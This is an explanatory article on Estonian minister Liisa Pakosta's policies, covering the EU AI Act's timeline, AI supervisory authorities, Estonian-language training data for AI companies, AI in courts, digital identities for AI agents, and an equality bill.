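A reform of the courts and a merger of the state's "IT houses", the agencies that build and run information systems for ministries, were under way in early 2026. Pakosta mentioned both while explaining why she had hired Mart Einasto, a manager with experience of difficult mergers, as an adviser. In remarks quoted in ERR News' *Justice minister hires advisors connected to Parempoolsed*, she called them complex organisational issues but did not say which courts or agencies would change, or what the state would save.

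In the winter of 2024–25, Estonia was considering leasing Tartu Prison to another country. Pakosta defended her plan by arguing that taxpayers should not pay to maintain an empty building and that closing it would eliminate jobs. Her conditions were that the other country cover all the risks, that Estonia take only prisoners with no chance of temporary leave, and that all of them go home well before their release.

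The Chancellor of Justice, Ülle Madise, asked whether foreign prisoners would get professional help in their own language. Pakosta told ERR News that such issues were "resolved", because prisons were already testing translation programs. Testing a program is weak evidence that the issue is resolved, particularly when a prisoner needs a doctor or psychologist.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and requires companies to be open about AI in certain other cases. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, starting with the bans and the duties for makers of general-purpose models. Most high-risk rules were due in August 2026 or August 2027, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus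 on AI enters into force today* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, ComplexDiscovery (2026) reports. Providers must also mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form, from 2 August 2026 for new systems and from 2 December 2026 for older ones, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

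Pakosta set out her view of the Act in April 2025, after meeting the Latvian minister Inga Bērziņa. She called for "simple solutions" so that small Estonian businesses could compete in using AI, according to The Baltic Times' *Estonian, Latvian ministers discuss development of AI, cyber threats* (2025). She also wanted companies to have access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test higher-risk systems under supervision, and said this testing had to be safe and fully legal. She warned that not all democracies could see the danger in the increasingly shameless use of deepfakes, which are fabricated images, video or audio of real people.

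In November 2025 the Government Office told her ministry to draft Estonia's position on the European Commission's proposed changes to the AI Act (Government Office of Estonia, *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett*, 2025). The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once technical standards were complete, or by a final deadline at the latest.

On 12 February 2026, the cabinet approved Estonia's position on the EU's digital simplification package. In the Government Office of Estonia's *Eesti seisukohad EL digivaldkonna lihtsustamise koondpaketi kohta (Omnibus VII)* (2026), the government supports a delay but asks for fixed dates so that companies and public bodies can plan. It also supports lighter duties for somewhat larger companies and warns against too much EU regulation of sandboxes. The EU did set fixed dates, but it is unclear how much Estonia's request contributed.

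This is the whole government's position, but it is close to what Pakosta had said about small firms and testing. It also had industry support. ITL (2026), the association of Estonian IT and telecommunications companies, included a section on practical and proportionate AI regulation in its position paper that March.

The government opposed some of the simplifications. It did not want to restrict people's right to see their personal data to data protection purposes, or to let companies report only high-risk data breaches. It also insisted that anyone significantly affected by an automated decision should be able to reach a human being and contest it.

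### Who supervises AI in Estonia

Estonia missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for appointing the authorities that enforce the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these authorities take complaints from anyone, can demand a system's documentation and source code, and can impose penalties. In June 2025, Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, had asked for a full list of Estonia's authorities.

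Estonia was one of six EU countries that had still appointed none by 17 June 2026, according to an overview by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI risks. Nine had finished, including Finland and Lithuania, and Latvia had published a plan. The entry for Estonia may be out of date, since the latest event it mentions is a meeting in September 2024. The Commission's list had no Estonian contact point in April 2026 either, but it also omitted those of Denmark and Finland, which had already named theirs by law.

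Pakosta's ministry has led the government's work on AI since January 2025, so she probably bears much of the responsibility for the delay. The Commission can open infringement proceedings over it. The delay also hinders her own priorities, because the Act relies on national authorities to set up the sandboxes she wants companies to use.

### Estonian texts for AI companies

Pakosta's most disputed idea about AI is that the state should help companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, by making Estonian texts widely available within the limits of copyright and data protection law. These models learn from enormous quantities of text, and far less of it exists in Estonian than in English. In her slides, *Tehisaru võimekuse arendamisest eesti keele ja kultuuri alal*, she argued that training a model costs billions and that Estonia's only option is to cooperate with the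 companies that can afford it.

In early 2025 her ministry announced that Meta, the owner of Facebook, would get access to a collection of almost 4 billion words that the Institute of the Estonian Language had developed. That evening the ministry changed the press release's title to say only that Meta was interested, and it told the newspaper *Postimees* that it had made no separate deal with the company, according to ERR News' *Estonia gives Meta access to 4 billion words for large language*.

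Asked what Estonia would be paid, Pakosta said she wanted companies to build Estonian into all their products and that money was not the point. She called the language's survival a constitutional objective. She denied that Estonians' personal data or media articles were part of the arrangement, but said talks were under way about ERR's archive. She said she would also meet China's DeepSeek if it asked, though she would treat countries with different values and legal systems differently.

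Prime Minister Michal rejected free access to media archives. He said such material should not go "for practically just a handshake" to the first company that asked. Culture Minister Heidy Purga called the data worth its weight in gold and complained that Meta did business in Estonia without paying taxes. Andres Jõesaar, an adviser at her ministry, accepted that the state might share a collection of words but not whole books, films and articles.

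Kristina Kallas, the education minister and leader of Pakosta's party, agreed with her in principle but wanted the copyright and data protection questions settled first. According to ERR News' *Ministers rule out giving Estonian content to AI companies for free*, Kallas also said that the institute's collection was not available to large AI systems, although Pakosta's ministry had described it as open data. ERR was reporting on a dispute about its own archive, but the ministers disagreed publicly.

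Pakosta's ministry then began preparing an amendment under which AI development involving personal data could count as research. She told the news site Delfi that AI would be able to read any public text not marked with an opt-out, since its "thinking" would count as equivalent to a researcher's. Liina Kersna, who chaired the Riigikogu's Cultural Affairs Committee, said legal experts had found nothing in existing law to prevent AI from using public texts. The amendment had no date for going to the government or parliament when ERR News published *Ministry mulling amendment to give AI access to public data in Estonian*.

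The institute's tests later gave her concern some support. In June 2026 it reported that models performed unevenly in Estonian, with simpler, cheaper ones often doing worse. Like Pakosta, it wanted more high-quality Estonian training data. This is a good reason to supply texts, but not necessarily to give them to companies for free.

### AI in courts and public services

In September 2025 Estonian courts used AI mainly for transcription and translation, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia AI Justice Atlas*. In a planned second phase, AI would also analyse evidence, help with legal research and draft decisions in standard cases, while judges would keep final responsibility. In 2020, before Pakosta became minister, Chief Justice Villu Kõve said that AI might handle some standard matters from beginning to end, with people involved only in disputes or appeals.

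Public bodies have also been developing AI systems, several at the initiative of the ministry in charge of the field, according to the National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2026). Christian Veske, who succeeded Pakosta as Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner, wrote to her about the risks in April 2026. In the commissioner's *Soovitused tagamaks võrdõiguslikkus Eesti digitaalvaldkonna meetmetes ja -õiguses* (2026), he warned that automated decisions could hide discrimination by sex, ethnic origin or age.

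His recommendations came from an EU-funded project in which her ministry was a partner, though the partnership does not commit her to them. The project mapped automated decision systems in the Estonian public sector, produced a checklist for finding bias, and trained officials and software developers.

Michal has led the government's most prominent AI plans himself. In January 2026 he and a group of entrepreneurs launched Eesti.ai, a national programme to spread the use of AI, first in education, health care and security. On 17 June he backed a proposal from the programme's advisory board to give AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person or company, their own digital identities. A user could then let an agent view data but not make payments, or limit how much it could spend.

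The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) credits the plan to Michal and the board and does not mention Pakosta. Her ministry coordinates the state's information systems, so it would probably have to do some of the work, but there is no evidence that the idea was hers.

Pakosta had presented Estonia's digital policy abroad earlier that month. On 1 June she and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, shared a 15-minute session called "Digital Innovation Without Borders: Announcement from Germany and Estonia". The next morning she gave a keynote on AI and the future of government. The conference programme lists only titles and times, so it doesn't show what the two countries announced.

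### The equality bill

Pakosta halted the previous draft of a new equality law in 2024, and her ministry then asked the law firm Sorainen for help. She said the ministry had requested preparatory material, not a bill.

In early 2025 she withheld a newly completed analysis from Veske, who had asked for it, and from the officials in the equality policy department. She said confidentiality would prevent confusion, and cited a provision of the Public Information Act that allows the government to restrict access to drafts and related documents before approval. That provision gave her a legal basis for keeping the analysis from the public, but it is less clear why Veske, whose duties as commissioner include advising the government on equality, should not have seen it.

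In October 2026 Pakosta said she wanted the Riigikogu to pass a bill before its term ended. According to Daily Baltic, she would not explain how the new draft differed from the one she had stopped. She did not think the delay was a problem, because Section 12 of the constitution already protects people from discrimination. She said the changes would be "extremely nuanced" and would make little difference to people's lives.

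The constitutional argument is weak. Section 12 was in force throughout her years as commissioner, but it did not close the gaps in the Equal Treatment Act or strengthen the commissioner's powers, which depend on ordinary law. She may be right that the changes in her own draft would matter little, but outsiders cannot judge that while its contents are secret.

Pakosta had said the bill needed to reach parliament by November for lawmakers to consider it at a normal pace. It seems not to have arrived by the end of that month.

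### Her position before the 2027 election

In early 2026 Pakosta hired two advisers with links to Parempoolsed, a small right-wing party without seats in the Riigikogu. Einasto had joined it in 2022 and run for it in the 2025 local elections. Marta Liisa Staalfeldt left it on 16 February 2026 after about two years as a member. At the time, Parempoolsed was polling at around 6 per cent and Eesti 200 was below the 5 per cent needed to enter parliament, so ERR News asked Pakosta whether she was planning to change parties.

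She replied, "I categorically reject that question." She said she had chosen both advisers for their competence and that refusing to hire someone over party membership would be discrimination, again citing Section 12. She added that Kristina Kallas had long employed an adviser from the Centre Party. Siim Kiisler, vice chairman of Parempoolsed, called the appointments normal and said that Eesti 200 had stopped functioning as a party. His party competes with Eesti 200, so he is not an impartial judge of it. The appointments alone are poor evidence that she meant to leave.

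Pakosta was still minister on 27 November 2026, when Daily Baltic's *Pakosta says current parliament will not change election deposit* (2026) reported her response to an opposition bill. The bill would have cut the deposit for each parliamentary candidate from 946 to 220 euros. Pakosta agreed that the deposit was too high and suggested lowering it or letting candidates collect signatures instead, but criticised the bill for lacking an impact analysis. She wanted the next parliament to decide, because by convention Estonia does not change election laws in the six months before a vote.

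If Eesti 200 wins less than 5 per cent of the vote in March 2027, Pakosta could keep a seat as one of its candidates only by winning it on her personal votes. The 1,731 votes she received in 2023 would be far too few.
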